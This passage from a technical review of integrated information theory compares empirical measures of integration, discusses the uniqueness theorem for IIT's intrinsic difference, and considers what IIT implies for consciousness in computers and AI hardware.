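An interventional measure can sometimes be calculated without intervening on the system. Barrett and Seth point out that an observer can estimate the TPM from a recording if the system visits every state many times. The system must also have no memory, and the recording must include anything that affects several units at once. The observer can then apply equal weights in the calculation without imposing them on the system. This method doesn't work for the alternating copy pair because its recording supplies only two of the TPM's four rows.

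However, the two families can disagree even when the TPM is known. Suppose each unit of a noisy copy pair comes on with probability 0.9 if the other was on, and 0.01 if it was off. The pair is in state 11 only about once every 120 ticks, but it eventually visits all four states, so an observer could recover the whole TPM. Whole-minus-sum is 0.65 bits if the states are weighted by their observed frequencies and 1.44 bits if they are weighted equally. Barrett and Seth say that, for ergodic systems, large samples blur the distinction between what a system does and what it could do, but this is true only of which states appear in the record, not how often.

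The two kinds of measure are guaranteed to agree when the system visits every state equally often and the formulas are otherwise the same. Barrett and Seth found similar agreement in their simulated networks. They extended the IIT 2.0 measure to continuous values, using a maximum-entropy distribution that kept each unit's observed variance but removed correlations between units. In a one-way chain and a one-way ring, the units' simultaneous values are already uncorrelated, so the empirical and maximum-entropy versions gave identical results, 0.0323 for the chain and 0.0645 for the ring. For a two-way ring they gave 0.128 and 0.131. For one network, the empirical value was about twice the maximum-entropy value, 0.250 compared with 0.125, because the minimum partition differed between the two distributions.

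A copy pair with equally likely errors in both directions also visits all four states equally often in the long run, however rare the errors are. Its whole-minus-sum value is 2[1 − h(η)], the same as under IIT 2.0, and approaches 2 bits as the errors become rarer. But if each unit makes one error in a million ticks, a recording of a thousand ticks has only about a 1 in 500 chance of containing any error. Almost every observer would see a pair that either never changed state or alternated between two states, and would report 0 or −1 bit respectively.

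## Whether the measures rank systems alike

Two measures of integrated information could give different values but still rank systems in the same order, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do with temperatures. If all the measures did this, researchers could use any of them to find out whether a brain is more integrated awake than under anaesthetic.

Two measures can also agree partially. *Rank correlation* measures how similar their rankings are, from 1 for identical rankings through 0 for unrelated ones to −1 for opposite ones. Even when the correlation is high, many pairs of systems can be ranked in opposite orders. For two normally distributed quantities, this happens to about 19 in every 100 pairs at a rank correlation of 0.82, and about 25 at 0.70. The measures don't even agree on which systems score zero, which would be the weakest useful form of agreement. The copy pair scores 2 bits on some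 measures and can score 0 on ψ, and the official versions of IIT also differ on it.

IIT's own measures apply to a system in one state, so anyone who ranks whole systems must also decide how to combine the states. Virmani and Nagaraj (2016), in *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information*, calculated IIT 3.0's Φ in every state for networks of three logic gates, each reading the other two. Three of their networks show how much the choice matters:

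| Gates | Φ in state 000 | Mean Φ over all states | Highest Φ in any state |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, XOR, XOR | 1.875 | 3.000 | 4.125 |
| XOR, XOR, OR | 2.937 | 2.568 | 4.187 |
| AND, AND, XOR | 0.357 | 1.422 | 4.500 |

The mean and the maximum put these networks in opposite orders, and the values for state 000 give a third order. Virmani and Nagaraj prefer the mean, which tends to be higher for networks with more XOR gates. They also propose a faster measure, Φ^C, based on how compressible the units' responses to perturbation are, and report that it orders networks of three to five gates much as the mean does. But Φ^C barely depends on the present state, so it can't reproduce rankings that change from state to state.

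### Two noisy units

Mediano and colleagues compared six of the empirical measures on simulated networks whose units take continuous values. Their smallest network has two units, A and B, and each updates by the same rule:

next value = a × (A + B) + noise

The number a is the strength of the coupling. The noise is normally distributed, and the noise reaching A has a correlation of c with the noise reaching B. With a fixed at 0.4, their formulas give these values in bits:

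| Measure | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum | 0.12 | −0.29 | −0.65 |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.24 |
| Φ* | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Φ_G | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| ψ | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Causal density | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Stochastic interaction ranks the pair of units with highly correlated noise far above the pair with independent noise, and whole-minus-sum reverses that order by a wide margin. In both pairs, the whole system carries 0.74 bits from past to present. But shared noise makes the units more alike, which lowers whole-minus-sum by increasing the information it subtracts twice, and raises stochastic interaction by increasing the simultaneous correlation it includes.

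Φ_G, ψ and causal density can rank the same systems differently, even though all three stay within the bounds that whole-minus-sum and stochastic interaction break. Compare the pair with a = 0.4 and independent noise with a second pair that has a = 0.45 and c = 0.9. Φ_G is higher for the second pair, at 0.39 bits against 0.30, but ψ and causal density are much lower, at 0.03 against 0.28 and 0.03 against 0.15 respectively.

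Reversals occur with independent noise as well as correlated noise. When the noise is independent, raising a from 0.35 to 0.45 lowers whole-minus-sum from 0.14 to −0.03 bits but roughly doubles causal density, from 0.11 to 0.21.

Mediano and colleagues wanted to measure *dynamical complexity*, in which the parts of a system behave differently from one another but still interact. They think a good measure should fall to zero as c approaches 1, because the units then become copies of each other. Φ*, ψ and causal density pass this test, and Φ_G fails it. But the connections are equally strong at every value of c, so a measure of what the connections contribute arguably shouldn't change with c. Anyone who wants to measure mechanism, as proponents of IIT do, has less reason to accept the test.

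### Larger networks

The larger simulated networks have eight units, and every measure uses the weakest division into equal halves. One test used six networks with different wiring, the same overall coupling strength and independent noise. The six measures produced three rankings:

| Measures | Networks, from highest value to lowest |
|---|---|
| Φ_G and ψ | One-way ring, optimised weighted, two-way ring, small-world, optimised binary, fully connected |
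| Whole-minus-sum and Φ* | One-way ring, optimised weighted, optimised binary, small-world, two-way ring, fully connected |
| Stochastic interaction and causal density | Optimised weighted, one-way ring, optimised binary, two-way ring, small-world, fully connected |

The two optimised networks came from earlier searches for wiring with high integrated information. The small-world network is a two-way ring with two long-range connections added.

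The rankings are similar. Any two disagree about only two or three of the 15 possible pairs of networks, which corresponds to a rank correlation between 0.77 and 0.89. Mediano and colleagues call this consistency "initially encouraging" for work with real data. However, ranking the six networks by the total information each carries from past to present gives exactly the same order as Φ_G and ψ, though that quantity doesn't compare the whole with its parts. The agreement may therefore be weak evidence about integration.

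The ranking also differs from what a network theorist would expect. The one-way ring is first or second on every measure but last on the *small-world index*, which is high for networks that combine tight local clusters with short routes between distant units. Mediano and colleagues report a rank correlation of about −0.4 between this index and several of the measures, but the rankings they print give −0.2 for Φ_G and ψ and about 0 for Φ*.

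The agreement weakens when the noise varies as well. The researchers increased the noise correlation in the optimised weighted network, and then in random networks, averaging over 50 of these at each setting:

| Measure | Two units | Optimised network | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum | Falls below zero | Weaker effect, stays positive | Falls |
| Stochastic interaction | Rises | Rises | Rises |
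| Φ* | Falls | Falls slightly | Rises |
| Φ_G | No change | Rises slightly | Rises |
| ψ | Falls | Rises slightly | Falls |
| Causal density | Falls | Falls slightly | Falls |

Φ* and ψ each change direction from one kind of network to another, so even a single measure's behaviour on two units does not reliably predict its behaviour on eight. The measures also respond differently to connection density. When the researchers added connections to the random networks while holding the overall coupling strength fixed, Φ_G kept rising, but the other five measures peaked at an intermediate density and then fell, because each connection became weaker. No two measures agreed consistently across all the analyses.

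### Comparisons with IIT 3.0

Measures that agree with one another could still all disagree with IIT's Φ. *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* compares several measures with exact IIT 3.0 values for its 2,032 random networks of three to six binary units. A unit turns on if more of its active inputs excite it than inhibit it. To get data for the measures that need recordings, the researchers put each network into every possible state and recorded what followed.

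Those measures give one value for a whole network, so the researchers compared them with the network's highest Φ in any state. Using the mean instead made little difference in this sample, unlike in the three networks above. The best measures had fairly high rank correlations with Φ:

| Measure | All networks | Without networks whose highest Φ is 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reachable states | 0.83 | 0.70 |
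| Φ* | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Lempel–Ziv complexity | 0.72 | 0.62 |

*Lempel–Ziv complexity* counts the distinct patterns in a recording and is low when the recording is easy to compress. Stochastic interaction and a measure based on mutual information had weaker correlations, below 0.54.

The right-hand column is more informative. Most of the networks had a highest Φ of 0, which means they were reducible, or of 1, which usually meant a simple one-way loop. The correlations for all networks therefore partly reflect how well a measure separates these two large groups. If the relationship among the remaining networks were like that between normally distributed quantities, even the best measures would put roughly one in four pairs of networks in the wrong order.

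A high correlation also doesn't show that a measure detects integration. The number of reachable states had the highest correlation in the table, but it doesn't measure whether a system can be divided. Two unconnected copy pairs can reach all 16 joint states of their four units, yet the highest Φ is only 1, the value for a single copy pair.

For most measures, a low score usually went with a low Φ, but networks with high scores varied widely in Φ. The researchers suggest using such measures as negative markers, to identify systems that probably have little integrated information. Φ* was less suitable for this because one cluster of networks had a high Φ* and a low Φ. The researchers think such overestimates may arise partly because IIT 3.0 cuts connections in one direction at a time and the measures for recorded data don't.

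The measures for recorded data could not track how Φ changes from state to state, because none of them gives a value for a single state. The Φ values they were compared with may also not be unique, because ties among purviews are likely in networks whose units treat all their excitatory inputs alike.

Shortcuts that keep IIT's formula did far better. Trying only the cuts that isolate one unit, or assuming that a cut creates no new concepts, gave values whose correlation with exact Φ was above 0.996. Assuming that the whole network is the complex gave values that accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in highest Φ. But all these shortcuts require the complete TPM, and their running time still grows exponentially.

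### Anaesthetised brains

Nobody can calculate IIT's Φ for a brain, so researchers who apply the other measures there compare them with behaviour. Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*, used functional MRI scans of humans, macaques, marmosets and mice, both awake and anaesthetised. They calculated several measures for every pair of brain regions and averaged the results. These are the changes they found under anaesthesia:

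| Species | Φ_R | Whole-minus-sum | Causal density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Falls | No change | Falls |
| Macaques | Falls | No change | No change |
| Marmosets | Falls | Rises | No change |
| Mice | Falls with one of two anaesthetic regimens | Rises | Rises in one comparison |

A researcher using Φ_R would conclude that anaesthesia reduces integration in all four species, but one using whole-minus-sum, the practical version of the 2008 measure, would conclude that it has no effect in two species and increases integration in the other two.

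The results differ because Φ_R adds redundant information, R, back to whole-minus-sum. If Φ_R falls and whole-minus-sum doesn't change, R must have fallen by about as much as Φ_R. In the marmosets R must have fallen by more, so whole-minus-sum rose. Anaesthesia therefore reduced both Φ_R and R, and whole-minus-sum measures only the difference between them.

Φ_R rose again when the human volunteers regained responsiveness, and when electrical stimulation of the central thalamus, deep in the brain, woke anaesthetised macaques. Luppi and colleagues found that four measures together explained 57 per cent of the variation in the macaques' arousal scores, and Φ_R accounted for about half of that.

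This is good evidence that Φ_R is more useful than whole-minus-sum for tracking anaesthesia. The correction behind Φ_R dates from 2019 and has a theoretical justification, so it wasn't designed to fit these scans. But the comparison left out stochastic interaction, Φ*, Φ_G and ψ. The results also depend on the common rule for redundancy, which can count different information as shared.

Averaging over pairs also ignores any integration among three or more regions. When Luppi and colleagues instead sampled 2,000 sets of six regions and divided each into two groups of three, the effects were stronger, and Φ_R fell under both mouse regimens. They say they did not intend to test any version of IIT.

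### Proxies and approximations

Some researchers have described measures of this kind as approximations to Φ. Barrett and colleagues object that one quantity approximates another only if both have definite values and there is a known limit on how far apart they can be. Newton's theory of gravitation approximates Einstein's for the path of a rocket, because physicists can calculate the largest possible error. Gross domestic product is only a proxy for a country's standard of living, because no formula connects the two. Barrett and colleagues hold that Φ has no definite value for a brain and so cannot be approximated from brain data.

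Their objection is weaker for a small discrete system with a known TPM. In IIT 3.0, the Φ of any candidate within a network is a lower bound on the Φ of the network's main complex. Checking only some of the cuts of every candidate gives an upper bound. The two bounds limit the error, so the shortcuts described above can give an approximation in Barrett and colleagues' sense.

Measures like Φ* and ψ can't approximate the value of Φ in IIT 4.0, even where it is well defined. They can't exceed 20 bits for 20 binary units, whereas Mayeux's circle of 20 XOR units, all on, has a Φ of more than 20 million ibits under the 2023 definition. At best, these measures could rank systems in the same order as Φ.

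A defender can reply that a proxy can be useful even if its error is unknown. Doctors can rely on an indirect measurement if it has proved accurate in cases where they could check it. Researchers could likewise check a proxy for integrated information against exact Φ in small systems, or against reports of consciousness in people.

The *perturbational complexity index* (PCI) is the strongest example of a measure checked against consciousness. To compute it, researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex, record the brain's electrical response at many points on the scalp, and measure how hard the response is to compress. Barrett and colleagues call PCI the most successful proxy. It is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakefulness, and clinicians have used it to assess patients with brain injuries.

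But this success supports PCI as a measure of consciousness without showing that it measures Φ. Arsiwalla and Verschure (2018), in *Measuring the Complexity of Consciousness*, point out that compression captures how varied a signal is but not, directly, how integrated it is, and that the exact relationship between compression and Φ is unclear. Barrett and colleagues add that the PCI results arguably fit other theories equally well, including global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to its different systems. A fall in PCI under anaesthesia can't test whether consciousness is Φ if the only reason to think that Φ also falls is that consciousness does.

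The same limit applies to Φ_R. Luppi and colleagues measured responsiveness, and they acknowledge that a person or animal can be conscious but unresponsive. Even if Φ_R matched consciousness perfectly, that would not show that it ranks brains in the same order as IIT's Φ.

### From small systems to large ones

Checking a proxy against exact values in small systems avoids this circularity. *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* treats passing this check as necessary but not sufficient for using a measure to test IIT. This is the right standard, because there are several reasons to doubt that a good result for six units would hold for a brain.

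The proxies were least reliable where Φ was high. Mean Φ grew with network size, and the share of networks with a Φ of zero shrank. If both trends continue, larger networks will increasingly fall in the range where a high proxy score is a poor predictor of Φ. The correlations for all networks would then overstate how well the proxies track Φ in larger networks, since they depend partly on easy cases that become rarer as networks grow.

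The kind of unit also matters. An earlier study of networks with more general logic gates found lower correlations between exact Φ and measures such as Lempel–Ziv complexity. The 2019 comparison considered several explanations and judged the difference in units the most likely. Real neurons differ from threshold units far more than one logic gate differs from another.

Testing a proxy on networks that resemble its intended target would help. To compare wakefulness with anaesthesia, a researcher needs a proxy that correctly ranks two states of similar networks, which is easier than ranking all possible systems. But the test networks must include the changes that anaesthesia causes, such as changes in how correlated the units are. Mediano and colleagues found that the measures respond to correlated noise in opposite ways, so a proxy that works when only the wiring varies could fail in this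 comparison.

The IIT measure that proxies are meant to track has also changed since 2019. All the networks in the comparison with IIT 3.0 are deterministic, so under the revised version of IIT 4.0 each has a φ_s of 0 when analysed unit by unit, and there would be no ranking for a proxy to match. Repeating the test for the current definition would require networks with noisy units, and exact calculation would still limit each network to about a dozen units.

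## Attempts to derive a unique measure from axioms

Measures of integrated information rank systems differently, so choosing one needs a justification. Tegmark's list of desirable properties still left seven candidates. Tononi's group has tried to arrive at a single measure by deriving it from IIT's axioms, the features that the theory attributes to every experience. In *Mechanism Integrated Information*, Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues (2021) consider a unique measure essential because the quantity and quality of consciousness cannot depend on a researcher's choice.

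A complete derivation would go from features of experience to postulates about physical systems, then to mathematical requirements, and finally to one formula. For example, the axiom that experience is specific corresponds to the postulate that a system must specify a particular cause state and effect state. The corresponding mathematical requirement is that the measure depend on one state instead of an average over all states. A uniqueness theorem supports only the last step, from requirements to formula.

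### The theorem

Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues (2020), in *A measure for intrinsic information*, imagine a person sealed in an enclosure who has to relay messages. The person sees each incoming symbol on a screen but can't inspect the wires that carry it. The first enclosure has a single noiseless wire, so the screen shows one of two symbols. The second has eight noiseless wires, so the screen shows one of 256. The third has one noiseless wire and seven that carry only noise, so the symbol shown is correct one time in 128.

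Relative entropy gives these enclosures 1, 8 and 1 bits. An engineer with access to both ends could reliably recover one bit per symbol from the third enclosure with an error-correcting code. But the person inside has to interpret each symbol individually, so Barbosa and colleagues want a measure that gives the third enclosure a much lower value than the first.

Let P be the probabilities of the symbols that the source may have sent, given the one on the screen, and let Q be their probabilities by chance. Barbosa and colleagues place three requirements on the difference D(P, Q), which Albantakis and colleagues match to IIT's postulates:

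| Property | Postulate | Mathematical requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | Existence | D is zero exactly when P and Q are identical |
| Specificity | Information | D is the largest value that some function f(p, q) takes for any single state |
| Intrinsicality | Intrinsicality | Combining two noiseless channels adds their values (*expansion*); adding a purely random channel with m states divides the value by m (*dilution*) |

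They prove that only one formula satisfies all three:

D(P, Q) = k · max [p log(p/q)]

The positive constant k only sets the unit. With k = 1, this is the intrinsic difference used in IIT 4.0, and it gives the three enclosures values of 1, 8 and 0.008 ibits.

Barbosa and colleagues published a proof of a slightly different version in 2021. It starts with outcomes that are certain. If two independent outcomes have chance probabilities q₁ and q₂, expansion requires that

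f(1, q₁q₂) = f(1, q₁) + f(1, q₂)

Under the theorem's conditions, only logarithms turn products into sums in this way, so f(1, q) = k log(1/q). Dilution then extends the formula to other probabilities. Adding m random states changes a probability of 1 to 1/m and must divide the value by m, which determines f for probabilities of ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on.

To extend the formula to the remaining probabilities, the proof uses a sequence that begins ¼, ⅓, ⅜ and approaches ½. Diluting each member by a suitable number of states gives a fraction already covered. For example, diluting ⅜ by 15 states gives 1/40. The proof also assumes that f is *analytic*, a strong form of smoothness that means its values on such a sequence determine it everywhere. The formula therefore holds for all probabilities. The rest of the proof rules out cases in which a different state might have given the maximum.

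The 2021 paper also extends the measure from messages to mechanisms. P is now the probabilities of a purview's states given the intact mechanism, and Q is their probabilities after a partition. For example, if unit A is on, B is certain to come on and C is 88 per cent likely to. If a full cut leaves each at 50 per cent, A's effect on B alone is 1 ibit, and its effect on B and C together is 1.60. Replacing C with a unit that is only 55 per cent likely to come on lowers the joint value to 0.63, because the gain in information no longer makes up for the uncertainty.

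### How much the requirements assume

The theorem depends heavily on dividing by exactly m. If random states divided the value by m² instead, p² log(p/q) would meet every requirement. More generally, for any positive c, p^c log(p/q) works with a divisor of m^c.

These formulas can give different systems the highest value. For channels whose wires are each correct about 88 per cent of the time, Barbosa and colleagues find that the intrinsic difference is 0.72 ibits with one wire, peaks at 2.41 with eight, and falls to 1.77 with sixteen. With p² in place of p, the peak would be at four wires.

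In 2021 Barbosa and colleagues conceded that someone might call the dilution factor "somewhat arbitrary". They replied that a measure of one state's causal power must fall by a factor of m when that state's probability does. This assumes that causal power is proportional to the probability p, which a critic who preferred p² would reject. Proportionality is the simplest choice and has a natural meaning, since it weights a message by how often it gets through, but the postulate that a system exists for itself doesn't require it.

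The versions also differ in how they treat states that become less likely. The 2020 formula takes the largest value of p log(p/q), so only states that are more likely than chance can determine the result. The 2021 version takes the absolute value of each term, on the grounds that a mechanism can have an effect by making a state less likely. IIT 4.0 again counts only increases in probability, which Zaeemzadeh and Tononi say matches the intuition that a cause should raise the probability of its effect.

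The 2020 and 2021 formulas can give different values and specify different states. Suppose a partition raises one state's probability from 0.4 to 0.7 and lowers the probability of each of three others from 0.2 to 0.1. The 2020 formula gives 0.20 ibits and selects one of the three states that the intact mechanism makes more likely. The 2021 formula gives 0.32 ibits and selects the state that the intact mechanism makes less likely.

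Each paper proves its own measure unique because each defines specificity differently. Even with the 2021 definition, a function that ignores decreases would satisfy causality, expansion and dilution. Only the assumption that f is analytic excludes this function, because it has a kink where p equals q, and no feature of experience seems to require a function without kinks. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi show that their upper bounds hold whether or not decreases are ignored, because a decrease can contribute at most 0.53 ibits, but values below those bounds can differ.

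### What the theorem leaves open

The intrinsic difference compares two probability distributions. IIT needs further rules to decide which distributions to compare and how to combine the results.

One such rule determines which partitions are allowed. The 2021 paper requires a partition either to divide the mechanism or to cut the whole mechanism off from the whole purview. Barbosa and colleagues argue that a single unit can't be reducible, so everything it does should count together. Without this rule, an analyst could test unit A's effect on B and C by cutting off C alone. The joint effect would then score 0.72 ibits instead of 1.60, and A's purview would be B alone.

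Allowing more than two parts can remove a mechanism. In another of their examples, two units have opposite effects on a third, so cutting both connections together changes nothing. Only a three-part partition makes this cut without disturbing the rest of the mechanism. The mechanism therefore has a positive value over its purview if the analyst considers only two-part partitions, but a value of zero if the analyst also considers three-part ones.

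The theorem also leaves open how to normalise losses for whole systems. Comparing raw rather than normalised losses would halve the copy pair's φ_s under the 2023 definition, from 2 ibits to 1.

IIT 4.0 also departs from the theorem in how it scores partitions. *System Integrated Information*, a 2023 paper that applies the measure to whole systems, selects the specified state by comparing the intact system with chance, then scores every partition by its effect on that state. A partition that makes the specified state more likely scores zero, even though it changes the system's behaviour. These scores therefore violate the causality requirement, under which only identical distributions score zero.

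IIT justifies its minima and maxima by its principles of minimal and maximal existence, which aren't among the theorem's requirements. The exclusion postulate can also be interpreted in more than one way. In 2021, Barbosa and colleagues inferred from it that a distinction with tied purviews should be left out of the structure until the tie is resolved. In 2023, Albantakis and colleagues kept such distinctions and chose the purview that gives the higher Φ.

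Defining Φ as a sum over distinctions and relations is a separate choice, and no comparable uniqueness theorem appears to support it. Barbosa and colleagues expected that they would need to adapt expansion and dilution for the system as a whole, because one extra unit doubles the number of possible distinctions. Counting only distinctions would halve the copy pair's Φ from 4 ibits to 2, and could lower Φ far more in larger systems.

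In 2021, Johannes Kleiner and Sean Tull published a general formalism that makes many of these choices explicit. In it, IIT is a template that must be filled in with a class of physical systems and their states, the permitted ways to divide them, a rule that assigns causes and effects to mechanisms, and a space of possible experiences. That space needs a measure of intensity and a measure of the distance between experiences. A fixed series of comparisons, minimisations and maximisations then assigns each system an experience and an intensity.

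Kleiner and Tull call any theory that fits the template "an IIT". IIT 3.0 is one example, and a version for quantum systems is another. The template follows IIT 3.0, so it doesn't include the later sum over relations. Changing the distance or the permitted divisions produces another IIT with the same general structure, which can assign a different amount of consciousness to the same system. A defender of any one version therefore needs an independent argument for each ingredient.

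### A requirement added after the theorem

*Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* revises the definition of intrinsic information, which tests the uniqueness claim from within the theory. Mayner and colleagues still treat the intrinsic difference as the unique measure of how two distributions differ. They apply it twice, once for specification and once for differentiation, and define intrinsic information as the smaller result. The theorem about the intrinsic difference therefore still holds.

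But the new intrinsic information lacks properties that the 2020 paper required of any measure of intrinsic information. A single unit that copies itself perfectly now scores 0, although its next state is certain instead of a matter of chance. This violates causality. If the analyst adds an unconnected unit that takes a random value at every tick, specification for the two together is ½ ibit and differentiation is 1, so their intrinsic information is ½. Adding pure noise has raised the value from 0, whereas dilution requires noise to lower a positive value and leave a zero unchanged. (The two units still have φ_s = 0 as a system, because they aren't connected.)

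The revised measure would also reverse the ranking that motivated the theorem. Both noiseless enclosures would score 0, while the enclosure with seven useless wires would keep its 0.008 ibits and rank first. A defender can fairly object that the enclosures receive messages from outside, while the new requirement concerns the alternatives that a system provides for itself. This objection doesn't apply to the example of the self-copying unit.

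Mayner and colleagues would say that the earlier mathematics captured only part of what the postulates require. Barrett and colleagues' explanation of the information axiom, which draws on the IIT wiki, gives this some support. They write that having one experience rules out others that the same physical substrate could have supported, so the axiom may have required considering alternatives all along. On this account, the 2020 formula was the only one that met the stated requirements, but those requirements were incomplete. A uniqueness theorem can't reveal such an omission, because it takes the list of requirements as given. It also doesn't establish that specification and differentiation should be combined by taking the smaller of the two.

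### From experience to postulates

Several critics doubt the earlier steps of the derivation. The philosopher Tim Bayne argued in 2018 that some of IIT's axioms aren't self-evident and that others are too weak to constrain a theory of consciousness. Hanson and Walker report that another philosopher, Kelvin McQueen, considers the inference from axioms to postulates invalid.

The exclusion axiom illustrates Bayne's concern. It holds that when an experience exists, no other experience with more or less content exists at the same time. According to the Scholarpedia article on IIT, axioms must be evident without derivation or proof. Barrett and colleagues, who are sympathetic to much of the theory, consider exclusion a reasonable assumption but say it isn't obvious from introspection. Someone who examines their own experience can identify its contents, but can't check whether part of the same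 brain supports a second, smaller experience. Yet this axiom supports the rule that only one of several overlapping systems is conscious.

Even someone who accepts the axiom has to decide what it means for a physical system. The premise that experience is definite doesn't imply that the system with the highest φ_s must be the conscious one. That conclusion also requires a link between existence and causal power, and a principle that favours the maximum.

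Hanson and Walker argue that a derivation can lose precision when translating axioms into postulates and when translating postulates into mathematics. They would accept a class of formulas instead of a single one if the formulas provably made equivalent predictions. The measures p log(p/q) and p² log(p/q) don't meet this standard, because they can rank the same two channels in opposite orders.

IIT's proponents don't present the postulates as logical consequences of the axioms. Albantakis and colleagues say they infer the postulates, and they describe IIT 4.0 as a more accurate translation of the axioms than earlier versions. In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, Albantakis (2025) describes the standard as a "good" explanation, a modest version of inference to the best explanation. Such an explanation should cover many facts in a unified and precise way, be consistent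 with itself and with other knowledge, be simpler than its rivals, and make testable predictions. She adds that researchers use small model systems to check the theory's coherence, and that this work helped produce the intrinsic difference.

This reply answers McQueen's objection, since an inference to an explanation doesn't have to be deductively valid. It also makes the revisions unsurprising. But several explanations may be equally good, so the axioms are no longer guaranteed to lead to one formula. Simplicity might favour p over p², but it wouldn't clearly settle which partitions to allow or whether a decrease in probability should count.

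Experiments could in principle decide between formulas that predict different conscious regions in the brain. Albantakis holds that theories of consciousness can be validated only against our own experience, in healthy adults who can report it. Researchers can calculate these formulas exactly only for very small networks, so they can't yet compare the results with anyone's reports.

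## Integrated information in computers and AI hardware

Under IIT, a language model's detailed descriptions of its own experience are not evidence that it is conscious. The theory assigns φ_s and Φ to physical units that affect one another, such as the components of a chip. A program, or a neural network that exists only as numbers in memory, is a pattern in the states of those units. As *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains, causal power in IIT depends on a machine's physical connections, regardless of what the machine runs at a higher level.

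In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch argue that simulating a brain gives a computer only a simulated Φ, just as simulating a giant star doesn't bend space-time around the computer. The computer also has a real Φ of its own, which depends on its circuits. Functionalists, who think consciousness depends on what a system computes, can reply that some things survive simulation, since a simulated calculator really adds.

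A theory can also consider both a system's internal causes and the program it runs. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) proposes a test that distinguishes a system with feedback from a lookup table that gives the same answers. Whether a stored-program computer passes this test depends on how both its hardware and its running program are organised.

### Loops in the hardware

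Because IIT evaluates the hardware, a feed-forward neural network doesn't automatically have zero integrated information. It would if each artificial neuron were a separate component and the wiring had no loops. But an ordinary processor computes one layer, stores the results, and reuses the same circuits for the next, and its clock and memory both depend on feedback.

The fast memory built into processors usually stores each bit in a loop of two inverters, components whose output is the opposite of their input. If one inverter is on, it keeps the other off, which keeps the first one on. If each inverter is treated as a unit, this loop is the copy pair with "on" and "off" swapped for one unit. Under the 2023 definition, it has a φ_s of 2 ibits and a Φ of 4, and it is a complex unless an overlapping set has an equal or higher φ_s. A chip running a purely feed-forward network could therefore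 contain an enormous number of tiny conscious entities unrelated to what the network computes.

A highly interconnected program can likewise run on hardware with few interactions. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) contrasts the algorithm of a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, with the graphics processors that run it. The parts of the algorithm are densely interdependent, while the processors run it by moving data back and forth in sequence.

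### A four-unit system and its 117-unit simulation

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compared a small system with a computer that simulates it exactly. The small system has four binary units, P, Q, R and S, and the computer has 117, arranged like a basic stored-program computer. *Only what exists can cause* (2022), an essay on free will by Tononi and others, had already used the same two systems.

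In the computer that Marshall and colleagues describe, four data registers hold the simulated values of P, Q, R and S, and other registers hold the target's TPM as a program. For a deterministic four-unit system, this table has 16 rows, each containing a four-bit next state, for a total of 64 bits. A *multiplexer*, a circuit that selects among several inputs, uses the simulated state to look up the next state. Buffers then hold the result until the clock allows the data registers to change. Each simulated step takes eight updates of the computer, and the simulation follows the target's sequence of states indefinitely.

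The four target units form one complex, with a high Φ for a system of that size. The computer as a whole has φ_s = 0 and breaks up into 24 small complexes, each with a Φ of 6 ibits or less. Marshall and colleagues report that this result holds across the system's states.

A system of 117 units is about ten times larger than the usual limit for exact calculation, but this computer's design makes the search easier. A clock normally drives the registers without receiving any signal back, and a system without return paths has φ_s = 0 as a whole. Marshall and colleagues add that the computer's *bottlenecks*, the central components that most signals must pass through, let them use computational shortcuts.

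Findlay and colleagues then replaced the target with four units that follow Rule 110, in which each unit's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The new target had a very different structure of causes and effects, but the computer needed only a new program to simulate it, and the computer's own complexes remained small and simple. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could reproduce a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating the neurons in their brain, without reproducing their experience.

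The conclusion depends on IIT's rules about grain. Every eight updates, the four data registers hold exactly the states of P, Q, R and S. If each register over eight updates could count as one macro unit, the computer would seem to contain a copy of the target with the same Φ. IIT rules this out because all four registers send their signals through the same multiplexer, and two macro units may not share a background unit in that way. Without that rule, IIT might give the simulation the same value as its target. Marshall and colleagues also say that the computer's intrinsic units don't match the parts that matter for its function. There are more than 10¹¹⁵ ways to group 117 units, too many to test, so the claim about coarser grains has to rest on arguments like these.

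φ_s also depends on background conditions. If the candidate consists of the four data registers, the clock is in the background, and IIT holds it in its present state when calculating effects. For most of the eight updates, that state keeps the registers from changing, so none of them affects the others and the four together have φ_s = 0.

The comparison also predates the requirement of alternatives that Mayner and colleagues introduced in 2025. Both systems are deterministic, so under the revised definition the target and all 24 of the computer's complexes have φ_s = 0 at this grain. The contrast between one large complex and many small ones then disappears, though it could return at a coarser grain or with noisy units. Marshall and colleagues propose adding randomness to both the target and the computer in future comparisons.

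### Larger computers

Marshall and colleagues argue that a larger computer of the same design could simulate any target system to any precision, but the architectural features that break up the small computer would break up the larger one too.

The definition of φ_s supports part of this argument. Suppose that two blocks of 1,000 units are joined by one connection in each direction. A cut that noises one of these connections loses at most 1 ibit but severs a million possible connections, so the loss per possible connection is at most one millionth of an ibit. The minimum partition can't have a higher loss per possible connection, and no partition of 2,000 units severs more than 4 million of them. The φ_s of the whole system is therefore below 4 ibits, and the same limit applies to equal blocks of any size.

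But this limit rises with the number of connections. With 1,000 connections in each direction, it is about 4,000 ibits, which is too high to show that the two blocks are separate complexes. It also gives no information about the inside of each block. Real AI chips have thousands of arithmetic circuits working in parallel, and the results of a calculation can change what is in memory or which instruction comes next, so these chips have more return paths than the model computer. The claim that they break up in the same way is plausible because their design is similar to the model computer's, but no one has proved it.

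### What an exact value would require

Nvidia's Blackwell processor, an AI chip announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors. If each transistor is one binary unit, the transition probability matrix has 2^208,000,000,000 rows, a number with about 63 billion digits.

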